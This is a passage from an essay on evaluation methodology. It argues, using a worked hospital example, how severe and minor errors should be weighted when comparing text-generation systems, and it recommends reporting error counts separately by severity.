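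The best argument for weights is that they can represent losses. If each kind of defect has an average cost, which is the chance that it leads to harm multiplied by the cost of that harm, then

Expected loss per unit = the sum, over all kinds of defect, of (defects per unit) × (average cost)

These costs are the right weights for keeping the total loss low. Suppose a hospital compares two note-taking systems on 1,000 notes each.

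| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 200 | 50 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty if a severe error costs 25 | 225 | 125 |
| Penalty if a severe error costs 100 | 300 | 350 |

System B looks better with the critical weight from MQM, and system A with the top weight from the Bell System. The two systems tie when a severe error counts as much as 150/2, or 75, minor errors. The hospital only has to decide whether the weight should be above or below 75, so it doesn't need an exact number. If a minor error wastes a minute of a doctor's time, nearly everyone would say that a wrong dose in a patient's record is worse than losing 75 minutes.

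Choosing between the systems implies a judgment about how much severe errors matter relative to minor ones, even if no one sets a weight. A hospital that buys system B accepts two more severe errors in exchange for 150 fewer minor ones.

The data behind this argument are weak, because System A's advantage rests on one severe error against three. If the two systems were equally prone to severe errors and made four between them, A would have one or none about 31% of the time. The difference in minor errors, 200 against 50, is almost certainly real. High severity weights therefore make the score depend mostly on the comparison with the least evidence, and readers who see only the total can't tell how few errors decided it.

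Some people would also object to counting a catastrophic defect in a sum at all, because no number of good sentences makes up for it. They are right about averages, since forty accurate sentences don't help a patient who takes a fatal dose.

The objection goes too far as a rule for choosing between systems. Taken literally, it would require a hospital to accept a system that made every note nearly unreadable if this lowered the chance of a fatal error by one in a billion. Enough small defects can also add up to a serious one, as when a patient dies because a doctor missed something in an unreadable note, which occasionally happens.

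The objection to weighting is much stronger when applied to how results are reported. The same error can harm a hospital, an insurer and a researcher to different degrees. If a report counts errors separately by severity, each of them can apply their own weights, but they can't recover those counts from a weighted total. Separate counts also let a buyer rule out systems with too many severe errors, then compare the rest by total loss.

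This works only if graders agree on which defects are severe, and Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they doubted that annotators would agree. Specific definitions can help. Ding instructs raters to count a slightly rounded number as a minor error and one with the wrong order of magnitude as a major error. For the pharmacist's leaflet, graders should disagree less about "any daily limit above the one on the packet" than about "dangerous advice", but someone would have to write such a rule for every kind of catastrophe they wanted to count.
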